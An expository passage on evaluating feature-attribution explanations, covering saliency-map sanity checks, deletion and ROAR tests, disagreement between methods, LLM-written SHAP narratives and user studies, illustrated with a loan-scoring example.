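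### Scrambling an image classifier

For images, an attribution method gives each pixel a number and displays the numbers as a *heatmap*, also called a saliency map. A heatmap that outlines a bird does not show that the network recognised the bird by its shape. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would also outline the bird without using the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the replacement test into an experiment:

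1. Compute a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

The experiments used a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The measures of similarity included the rank correlation between pixels and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images.

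| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How quickly the output changes with each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | A coarser map based on the last convolutional layer | Passes |
| Guided BackProp | The gradient, with negative values discarded on the way back through the network | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Gradients multiplied by pixel values or their distance from a baseline | Mixed |

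The mixed result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the values. Randomising the top layers removed almost all correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps. The absolute values remained similar, and the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. A viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so each image's label was random. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape determined the label. If a heatmap of a medical scan looked the same whether the network was trained on doctors' real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

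### Why a random network can outline an object

Part of the reason is the way image networks process pixels. A *convolutional* network slides a small filter across the image, multiplying neighbouring pixels by the filter's weights and adding the results. It then usually sets negative totals to zero, a step called *ReLU*.

One example uses a single row of pixels, whose brightness jumps from 1 to 3 in the middle, and a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, −1 and −0.5. The output is the sum of all the filter's totals after ReLU.

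| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the even areas, every total is positive, so each pixel affects the output through all three weights, and its gradient is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Near the jump, two of the totals are negative and ReLU sets them to zero, so the nearby pixels lose some of their influence and their gradients differ from 0.5. The heatmap therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for two-dimensional images. The gradient can still pass their test, because different weights would produce different values around the edge.

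Multiplying the gradient by the input also preserves the input image in the heatmap. The background of a handwritten digit has a pixel value of 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the digit's outline remains whatever the network does. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that this multiplication carries the input's pattern into the heatmap. They report that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

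This behavior can be correct. The applicant who earns exactly the average income gets a contribution of 0 whatever the weight on income, and a pixel that equals its baseline should get 0 for the same reason. However, it is a mistake to treat the outline as evidence about the network.

Guided BackProp has a more serious problem. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that, for a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the Guided BackProp heatmap is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

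The proof uses the fact that a filter responds to a patch of the image, meaning it gives a positive total, only if it resembles the patch at least slightly. Guided BackProp adds up the filters that responded and count in favour of the class. Their random differences cancel out, leaving what they have in common, which is the patch. The ordinary gradient also includes filters that count against the class, so the resemblance cancels too and leaves random noise. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, about a thousand are enough for a fairly accurate reconstruction.

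Nie and colleagues extended the result to deeper random networks, but trained weights don't satisfy its assumptions, so they also tested a trained network on a photograph of a tabby cat. The gradient heatmap changed greatly when they computed it for a different class, while the Guided BackProp heatmap hardly changed. This is a useful replacement test because it keeps the model and changes the class being explained. A heatmap that is the same for "tabby" and a randomly chosen class can't show why the network preferred "tabby".

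### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images made some methods look worse than they are. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it. Similar heatmaps for the two networks would then be correct and wouldn't show that the method ignores the network.

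They designed two tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In the first, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and the other to identify the digit. In the second, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object for each trained network, and these maps differed clearly from its maps for random networks.

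These results show that Guided BackProp can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably, since the evidence is mainly example heatmaps from tasks designed to bring out a difference. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method can score very well on these checks by producing noise. Two unrelated random maps have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would appear highly sensitive to the network. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an unfair advantage.

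Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising a network's layers from the output downwards leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. If the first layer of a lender's network discards the postcode, an explanation should give postcode a score of 0 however thoroughly the lender randomises the later layers. Only a worse explanation would change that score. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. If one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, then by their formula the chance that random weights let the weaker group match or exceed the stronger one's positive contribution is at most about 3%. Many networks also have *skip connections*, which copy signals past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output.

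These problems help explain why two kinds of test disagree. Guided BackProp did worse than some gradient methods in the randomisation test, but better than them in tests that blur the most highly rated parts of an image. Binder and colleagues still accept that a good explanation should respond to changes in the model. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether it does, not to rank methods that pass.

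Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One averages the heatmaps for 50 slightly altered copies of each image, which removes much of the noise. In their experiments, the averaging made gradient methods look less sensitive to the network and slightly narrowed the differences between methods. The largest difference in similarity fell from about 0.50 to 0.46 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 for another.

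The other repair replaces similarity with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a map's values are spread over their range. It randomises the whole network and calculates

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A method that always returns noise has high entropy both times, so it no longer gets a good score. But entropy doesn't depend on which pixel has which value. If the contributions of income, debt ratio and postcode changed from 4, 15 and 0 to 15, 0 and 4, the entropy would stay the same, even though every contribution had changed. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues compared was consistently best by this measure, and none reached the theoretical limit of randomness.

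A fair test would combine several of these corrections:

- Randomise the whole network, or start with the layers nearest the input.
- Keep the signs of the contributions, and don't rescale each map by its own smallest and largest values.
- Average out noise, and include a random heatmap for comparison.
- Use some tasks in which a trained network and a random one should respond to different parts of the image.
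- Treat the result as a pass or a fail.

Even passing the test fairly shows only that the explanation depends on the model. A program that calculated the first applicant's contributions correctly and then reversed the signs would report −4 for income and −15 for debt ratio. Its output would always be wrong, even though it would change with every new model.

### Whether people notice a faulty model

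In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can use heatmaps to spot a faulty model. Their 54 participants played quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs along with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models were normal, and others had been trained on wrong labels, had a randomised top layer, had learned to rely on the background, or had to classify breeds they had never seen.

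People rejected most of the faulty models, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely cited the heatmaps as a reason. The model that relied on the background was a better test of the heatmaps, and people were unsure about it. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the normal model. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Most people noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model.

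The heatmaps did contain evidence of this fault. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. Heatmaps from all the methods closely matched the maps expected from the background alone, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 out of 1. On a stricter comparison, against maps with no weight on the animal, the scores were only 0.06 to 0.70.

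Labelling errors were much harder to see. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the heatmaps for these images looked much the same as with correct labels. An attribution can therefore reveal one kind of fault but not another. The study may also understate the value of heatmaps in specialised work, because most people can recognise a wrongly labelled dog without help, while a wrong diagnosis from an X-ray is less obvious.

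### Turning contributions into prose

A sentence can pass or fail the replacement test just as a heatmap can. Here are two sentences about the first loan applicant:

- **Bad:** "She has a modest income of 40,000 and a high debt ratio of 60%, so the system considers her a risk."
- **Good:** "She scored 19 points above the average applicant, with 15 points due to her debt ratio of 60% and 4 to her income of 40,000."

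The feature values in the bad sentence are correct, and the word "so" makes them sound like reasons. But the lender that scores applicants only by postcode could send her the same sentence. The good sentence would be false if that lender sent it, because all 19 points would be due to her postcode.

Many developers now use language models to write such sentences. *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes the basic method, which is to put the features and their SHAP values into a prompt and ask for an explanation in plain language. The language model only has to report numbers that another program has already calculated, so it doesn't have to work out how the prediction came about.

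*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) is a more elaborate version with two parts. The *Narrator*, which uses GPT-4o, receives the name, value and SHAP contribution of each of the features that contributed most. It also receives a short description of what the model predicts, including the units, and a few sample explanations written by the user, whose style it imitates. For a house, it might turn a living area of 2,090 square feet and a contribution of 16,382.07 into a sentence about a $16,400 increase in the predicted price.

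The *Grader*, a separate instance of GPT-4o, compares the text with the original numbers. It gives 0 or 1 for accuracy and up to 2 for completeness, and judges whether the style matches the samples. The conciseness score depends on word count. The Grader marks each text five times and averages the results. If the total is too low, the system can show the user an ordinary chart instead.

Zytek and colleagues report that the Narrator can score highly on all four measures, especially with good samples, but that grading remains difficult in complex domains. These scores depend on the Grader's accuracy. An early version of the Grader regularly missed errors in the direction of a feature's contribution when the feature's value was correct, so a sentence could restate the input perfectly, reverse its effect and still pass. The researchers added an explicit instruction about direction and had the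 Grader reason step by step.

A sentence can also go wrong in ways other than direction:

| Sentence about the first applicant | Error |
|---|---|
| "Her income lowered her score by 4 points." | Sign |
| "Her debt ratio raised her score by 60 points." | Size, with the feature value in place of the contribution |
| "Her score is high mainly because of her income." | Order |
| "Her debt ratio accounts for 15 of her 64 points." | Reference, because the 15 is part of the 19-point gap |

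Zytek and colleagues checked the Grader's accuracy scores on 50 texts, including eight with wrong values and eight with wrong directions, but they had no separate category for a wrong order or reference. Their completeness scale also gives full marks to an explanation that includes all the features, values and directions, even if it omits the size of each contribution. "Her debt ratio of 60% and her income of 40,000 both raised her score" would get full marks, although it leaves out that debt contributed almost four times as much as income.

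The reference is easy to omit because the Narrator's basic input doesn't include it. In the house example, the sample text attributes about $16,200 to the "presence" of a second floor. But that contribution is relative to the reference houses, some of which may also have second floors, so removing the floor could change the predicted price by a different amount. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, and a prose version of the attribution needs to include at least the reference.

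Another sample explains a prediction that a boy will fail a class partly by stating that male students tend to be more likely to fail. The contribution assigned to his sex shows only how the model used it for this prediction, so it doesn't support a claim about how often boys fail. Because the Narrator imitates its samples, it could repeat this kind of mistake in explanations for other students.

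For a short list of reasons, a lender could avoid most of these problems by using a fixed sentence with blanks for the feature, value, contribution and reference. The result would be less pleasant to read, but it couldn't reverse a contribution's sign. If the lender prefers a language model, it should use ordinary software to check the sign, size and order of every contribution in the text, which only requires comparing numbers.

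### When a language model explains its own decision

Some lenders might skip the attribution and ask a language model to both assess an application and explain the decision. Zytek and colleagues mention research in which language models explain predictions directly, and warn that this can introduce errors or invented details. Unlike the Narrator, such a system has no separately calculated contributions to check the explanation against.

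Suppose the language model rejects the first applicant and cites her debt ratio of 60% and her income of 40,000. Both facts are on her form and are plausible reasons for rejection. But the model could have written the same explanation if the decision had depended on her postcode instead. A second language model, given only the form and the word "rejected", would probably produce similar reasons.

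To check the explanation, the lender has to run the first model on altered forms. If the model still rejects the applicant when her debt ratio is changed to 20%, but accepts her when only the postcode changes, the stated reasons are at best incomplete. Asking for a longer explanation would only produce more text to check.

### When readable features distort the contribution

Even a faithful sentence is of little use if the reader can't understand the feature it mentions. Features they couldn't understand caused most of the child welfare screeners' confusion. A reader should be able to tell which fact a value describes, what its units are and how to check it.

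A well-written description can hide errors in the features it reports. In Explingo's data about PDF files, a sample text describes a file with 180 KB of metadata and a total size of 7 KB. The metadata is part of the file, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or have the wrong unit, and nobody could use the description to check the file.

Translating a feature into familiar terms can also change what its contribution means. Converting a standardised income back to thousands is harmless, but converting the logarithm of income back to income can mislead. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum that includes the logarithm of income, and the reference cases are two people who earn 20 and 80 thousand. Their average income is 50 thousand, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to an income of 40 thousand, so an applicant who earns 40 thousand gets an income contribution of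 0. An explanation that compared her with "the average income of 50 thousand" would be wrong, even if it translated her own income correctly.

Combining columns after computing their Shapley contributions can also cause problems. Suppose a model adds 90 points only when three yes/no columns are all "yes", and the reference has "no" in all three. Each column contributes 30. If two of the columns come from the same question on a form, a developer might combine them into one readable feature and add their contributions. That question then gets 60 and the other gets 30. If the Shapley calculation instead treats those two columns as one feature, each question contributes 45. For a model with interactions, the developer should group the columns before computing the contributions and use the same groups when describing the features to the reader.

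## Measuring whether an attribution is accurate, stable and useful

An attribution that passes a randomisation test depends on the model, but its numbers can still be wrong or unhelpful. Before relying on +15 as the contribution of the first applicant's debt ratio, a lender needs to answer four separate questions:

1. Did the program compute the intended quantity accurately?
2. Does that quantity match what the model does? This is *faithfulness*.
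3. Does it stay about the same under small changes of input, repeated computation or retraining? This is *stability*.
4. Does it help its reader with a particular task?

An explanation can do well on one question and badly on another. Here are four explanations of the first applicant's score:

| Explanation | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Income +5.5, debt ratio +13.5 (exact conditional contributions) | Computation | Faithfulness, if the test is to set her income to the average, which lowers her score by 4 |
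| Income +10, debt ratio +9, the same for every applicant | Stability | Faithfulness |
| Income +12, debt ratio +20 (compared with one random applicant, who earns 70 and has a debt ratio of 20) | Faithfulness, for that comparison | Stability, because the next run picks somebody else |
| Income +4, debt ratio +15 (exact marginal contributions) | Computation, faithfulness and stability | Usefulness, if she wants to know whether the clerk typed her debt ratio correctly |

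Judging whether an attribution is plausible does not answer any of the first three questions. If the lender scores people by postcode, the true attribution is "postcode +19", even though it looks absurd and the false "debt ratio +15, income +4" looks sensible. Sarpong and Commey point out that some common tests do not separate plausibility from accuracy. One test checks whether a heatmap falls inside a box that people drew around the object in a picture. If the network relies on the background, a heatmap that correctly shows this will fail.

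### Deleting and inserting features

The usual tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the output changes. A *deletion* test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest. Removing a feature usually means replacing its value with something uninformative, such as the feature's average. An *insertion* test starts with every feature replaced and restores the real values in the same order. If the ranking is right, the output should change quickly at first in both tests.

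For the first applicant, deleting the debt ratio lowers the score from 64 to 49, and deleting income as well lowers it to 45. Deleting the postcode does not change the score.

| Test and order | Start | One feature | Two features | All three | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: debt ratio, income, postcode | 64 | 49 | 45 | 45 | 49.5 |
| Deletion: postcode, income, debt ratio | 64 | 64 | 60 | 45 | 59.5 |
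| Insertion: debt ratio, income, postcode | 45 | 60 | 64 | 64 | 59.5 |
| Insertion: postcode, income, debt ratio | 45 | 45 | 49 | 64 | 49.5 |

The last column gives the *area under the curve*, which is the average height of the line joining the four scores. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion, so the correct ranking scores best on both tests. Both tests depend only on the order of the features, so an attribution of +1 for income and +18 for the debt ratio would score the same as the correct one.

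Like the marginal value function, deletion can create impossible inputs. Replacing a retired applicant's age with the average might produce a 41-year-old with 45 years of employment. If the score then jumps, age may have mattered, or the model may behave oddly on such inputs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of the originals correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. Networks trained on altered photographs got 63.53% right. Most of the useful information had therefore survived the alteration, and the first network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained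 on.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

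The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. The comparison includes a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections. The test removed the pixels each method ranked highest, trained five new networks on each altered data set, and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients, Guided BackProp and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy estimates, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad also combines many estimates, but it did worse than a single one.

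However, the retrained network differs from the one the attribution explained. Suppose a lender records income twice, once in thousands and once in single units, and its model uses only the first column. A faithful attribution ranks that column highest. If the lender deletes it and retrains, the new model uses the other column and is just as accurate, so the attribution appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy has been removed.

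ROAR also rewards blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing one method's heatmaps brought its ROAR result level with the best methods in the comparison. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) examined the effect more systematically by blurring heatmaps with two simple filters. The filters had no access to the network or the images, so they could not add information about the network. Yet one filter improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to be fairer, the counts were 76 and 78.

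The shape of the deleted area explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using the model, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. Retrained networks were 71% accurate with scattered pixels missing and 28% with a rectangle missing. A network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a missing head that way.

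This doesn't prove that blurring makes a heatmap worse, since blurring might remove noise and make the remaining information easier to use. The 81 comparisons also overlap, and many of the improvements were small. But a better ROAR score is not enough to show that a heatmap contains more information about the model.

### Models with known answers

Testing an attribution is much easier when the tester knows the right answer. For the loan formula, a tester can calculate every marginal contribution by hand and compare the results with a program's output. Most models are too complicated for this, so researchers build a known fact into the test and check whether the attribution reveals it.

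Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text models in which Bastings and colleagues add a telltale word to the training texts, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an attribution ranks it near the top. A lender could do the same with a made-up branch code that matches the outcome for most past borrowers. The lender would need to confirm that the model relies on the code, because the model might ignore it. Even then, an attribution method that finds an obvious planted clue may miss a subtle one.

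Knowing how the data were generated does not tell us how the model works. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the answer. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 unrelated ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look like a good one, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

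The ROAR paper presents this result as a success for the method, which it is if the goal is to find features that predict the answer. But all 16 features contained different amounts of the same random disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 features unrelated to the answer to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Removing those 12 without retraining would then make the model's predictions worse. A faithful attribution should therefore give them some credit, even though they don't help predict the answer on their own.

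### How a test can favour one method

Deletion tests and Shapley values both require a rule for replacing removed features. A Shapley attribution has an advantage in a deletion test that uses the same rule.

The earlier example of a feature and its copy shows how large the advantage can be. The model returns the first feature, both features are 1, and the average output is 0.5. Suppose a test keeps one feature at a time, fills in the other, and compares the output with the average plus the kept feature's contribution. Adding up the squared errors for the two features gives:

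| Attribution | Error with marginal filling | Error with conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (0.5 and 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional (0.25 and 0.25) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each attribution scores best on the test that uses the same value function, so the result can't show which attribution is better because it depends on which test was chosen.

The same applies to *infidelity*, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe. It is the average squared error in predicting how random changes to the input affect the output, where each prediction multiplies the change by the feature's attribution. Lowering the first applicant's income by 1 thousand raises her score by 0.4. Multiplying this change by the weight on income, −0.4, gives exactly that rise. Multiplying it by her contribution of +4 gives a fall of 4 points, so the squared error is 4.4², or 19.36. The contribution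 is correct, but its error is large because infidelity treats attributions as slopes.

Small changes cause even more trouble with decision trees. For the lender whose score jumps from 20 to 60 at a debt ratio of 40, tiny changes around a ratio of 60 do not change the score, so an attribution of 0 does best on this test and the correct contribution of +20 does badly. A tester should therefore choose the replacement rule and the size of the changes to suit the reader's question before comparing methods.

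Sarpong and Commey also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure is often ranked lowest by another. They recommend reporting several measures, including any that conflict.

### When methods disagree

No test is decisive, so people often run several attribution methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

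The interviewees rarely compared attribution values, since 24 of them thought the values from different methods weren't comparable. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. *Feature agreement*, for instance, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *sign agreement* counts only the shared features that also have the same sign.

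The loan example shows why the choice of measure matters. With the average applicant as the baseline, the first applicant's income and debt ratio contribute +4 and +15. With an applicant who has no income or debt as the baseline, they contribute −16 and +30. Both attributions rank debt ratio first and income second, so feature agreement is 100%. Sign agreement is only 50% because income's contribution changes sign, although both attributions are correct.

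Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four data sets: two tabular, one of news articles and one of photographs. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has more features. For the news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

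Much of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. For the first applicant's income, the slope is −0.4 and the contribution is +4, so the two kinds of method would give opposite signs even if both were calculated perfectly.

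In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (24 elsewhere in the paper) conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7% of the time it was. They commonly cited a method's theory or publication date, or said that one explanation matched their intuition. People can judge by intuition only whether an explanation is plausible, so relying on it could easily lead them to the wrong one.

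The paper reports that 12 of the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements at work (86%) described either a personal rule of thumb for resolving them or no way to do so. With so few respondents, the percentage is a rough guide at best.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more. This could produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because two methods can share the same flaw. Sarpong and Commey suggest a better first step: checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, value function and reference. The next step is to measure each method's approximation error, and any disagreement that remains deserves investigation.

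### Eight kinds of Shapley value

How useful an attribution is depends on the reader's task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested three tasks on simulated users and then real people. Faithfulness mattered for spotting a forbidden feature and predicting the model's output, while stability mattered for "what if" questions. A lender that optimises a single score for explanation quality could therefore make its explanations more useful for one task and less useful for another.

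Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the usual measures predict how people respond to an explanation. They compared eight formulations of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in unknown features, using data on maternal health, German credit, home equity credit, income and real card fraud. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted tree model on each data set.

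To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict each feature's contribution instead of calculating it anew for each case. The last column below shows how often the predicted top feature matched the one found by KernelSHAP, which is much slower.

| Formulation | Source of unknown features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top feature matches |
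|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Mean baseline | Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Uniform | Random values within a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 86% |
| Marginal | Whole reference cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Joint-marginal | Reference cases, separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Conditional | Similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | Altered cases with a target prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 53% |
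| Filtered conditional | Cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 90% |

No formulation was best on every test. The zero baseline was best at deletion, which would be expected if the test also replaced deleted features with zeros. The filtered conditional version, which resembles comparing the first applicant with approved applicants, was best at insertion and concentrated its contributions on the fewest features, but it was also the least stable when the input changed slightly. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between data sets and models.

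The counterfactual version had the wrong top feature almost half the time, and the conditional version had it wrong more than a third of the time. For these two versions, it is hard to accept Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' conclusion that their approximations were accurate enough for the differences to reflect the formulations themselves.

### What the 37 reviewers did with them

Thirty-seven people then completed 3,735 case reviews in total. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest contributions, short written reasons, and the feature values. Reviewers marked each case as risky or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. Each person saw different formulations in random order, without knowing which was which, and some cases had no explanation.

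The results are *odds ratios*. A ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the same odds as with the average explanation for clarity. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Formulation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
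| Uniform | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

No formulation reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects that a lender would care about. The 95% confidence interval for the joint-marginal version is about 0.81 to 1.74. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this interval would put their accuracy with one between 77% and 87%. The interval for the marginal version, about 0.53 to 1.09, would put it between 68% and 81%. The study is therefore much better evidence that a large benefit is uncertain than that explanations make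 no difference.

Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions. The uniform version had almost no effect and the marginal version's small rise could be chance, so the abstract's description of the increase as consistent is too strong. The two versions with the largest increases also had the least accurate approximations, so people can evidently become more confident after reading an explanation that often puts the wrong feature first.

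Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but these ratios don't show whether reviewers accepted more of the model's mistakes.

The usual measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear or which would make them confident. The zero baseline and the filtered conditional version won the deletion and insertion tests, but reviewers found them the most confusing. Reviewers also tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features. Every chart showed four features, so the experiment couldn't test whether a shorter list would be easier to read.

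This does not discredit deletion as a test of faithfulness, because an explanation can match the model and still confuse people. The researchers sensibly recommend using measures like deletion to debug explanations, and testing with people to learn whether the explanations help.

Several features of the study limit what a lender can conclude from it. Only five of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts, and 25 already knew about Shapley values. The paper also doesn't specify what remained on the review screen when there was no explanation. If the score was removed too, the study can't separate its effect from the explanation's.

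Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, and two of them also worked on both earlier fraud experiments, so the new results are not fully independent support for the old ones. Feedzai has little obvious reason to exaggerate the failure of explanations, but its needs shaped the study. For example, the researchers left out causal methods partly because these are too slow for live fraud systems. They released the review records, so others can check the analysis, but the fraud data set is private.

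### What to report with an attribution

Readers can't judge an attribution without knowing how somebody produced and tested it. Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items, which the lender could complete for the first applicant as follows:

| Item | Statement for the first applicant |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, output and input | The loan formula's risk score of 64, for an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 60% and the postcode 4127 |
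| 2. Features and display | Three separate features, with signed contributions in points |
| 3. Reference | All applicants, with an average income of 50 thousand, debt ratio of 30% and score of 45 |
| 4. Value function | Marginal |
| 5. Method of calculation | Exact: each weight times the distance from the average |
| 6. Properties | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | None, because the averages cover the whole pool |
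| 8. Sanity check | With the postcode model, the contributions change to 0, 0 and +19 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Setting the debt ratio to its average lowers the score by 15, and setting income to its average lowers it by 4. A change of 1 thousand in income changes its contribution by 0.4 |
| 10. Known problems | Income and debt are related, so conditional contributions would differ (+5.5 and +13.5). None of these figures shows what causes default |

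Item 7 needs particular care. Sarpong and Commey use 1,000 reference cases in their example report for a tree-based credit model and state that it has no sampling error, which is true only if those cases are the whole reference. If incomes in the loan example have a standard deviation of 20 thousand, the income contribution of +4 would have a standard error of about 0.25 points with a random sample of 1,000 applicants and 0.8 points with 100. The lender should report that standard error.

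Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, and it covers the first three questions better than the fourth. A lender should add who the attribution is for, what they will use it for, and any evidence that it helps them. For the first applicant, that entry might read, "This attribution is for explaining why the score is above average. It is not for checking the application form or choosing what to change. We have not tested it with applicants."
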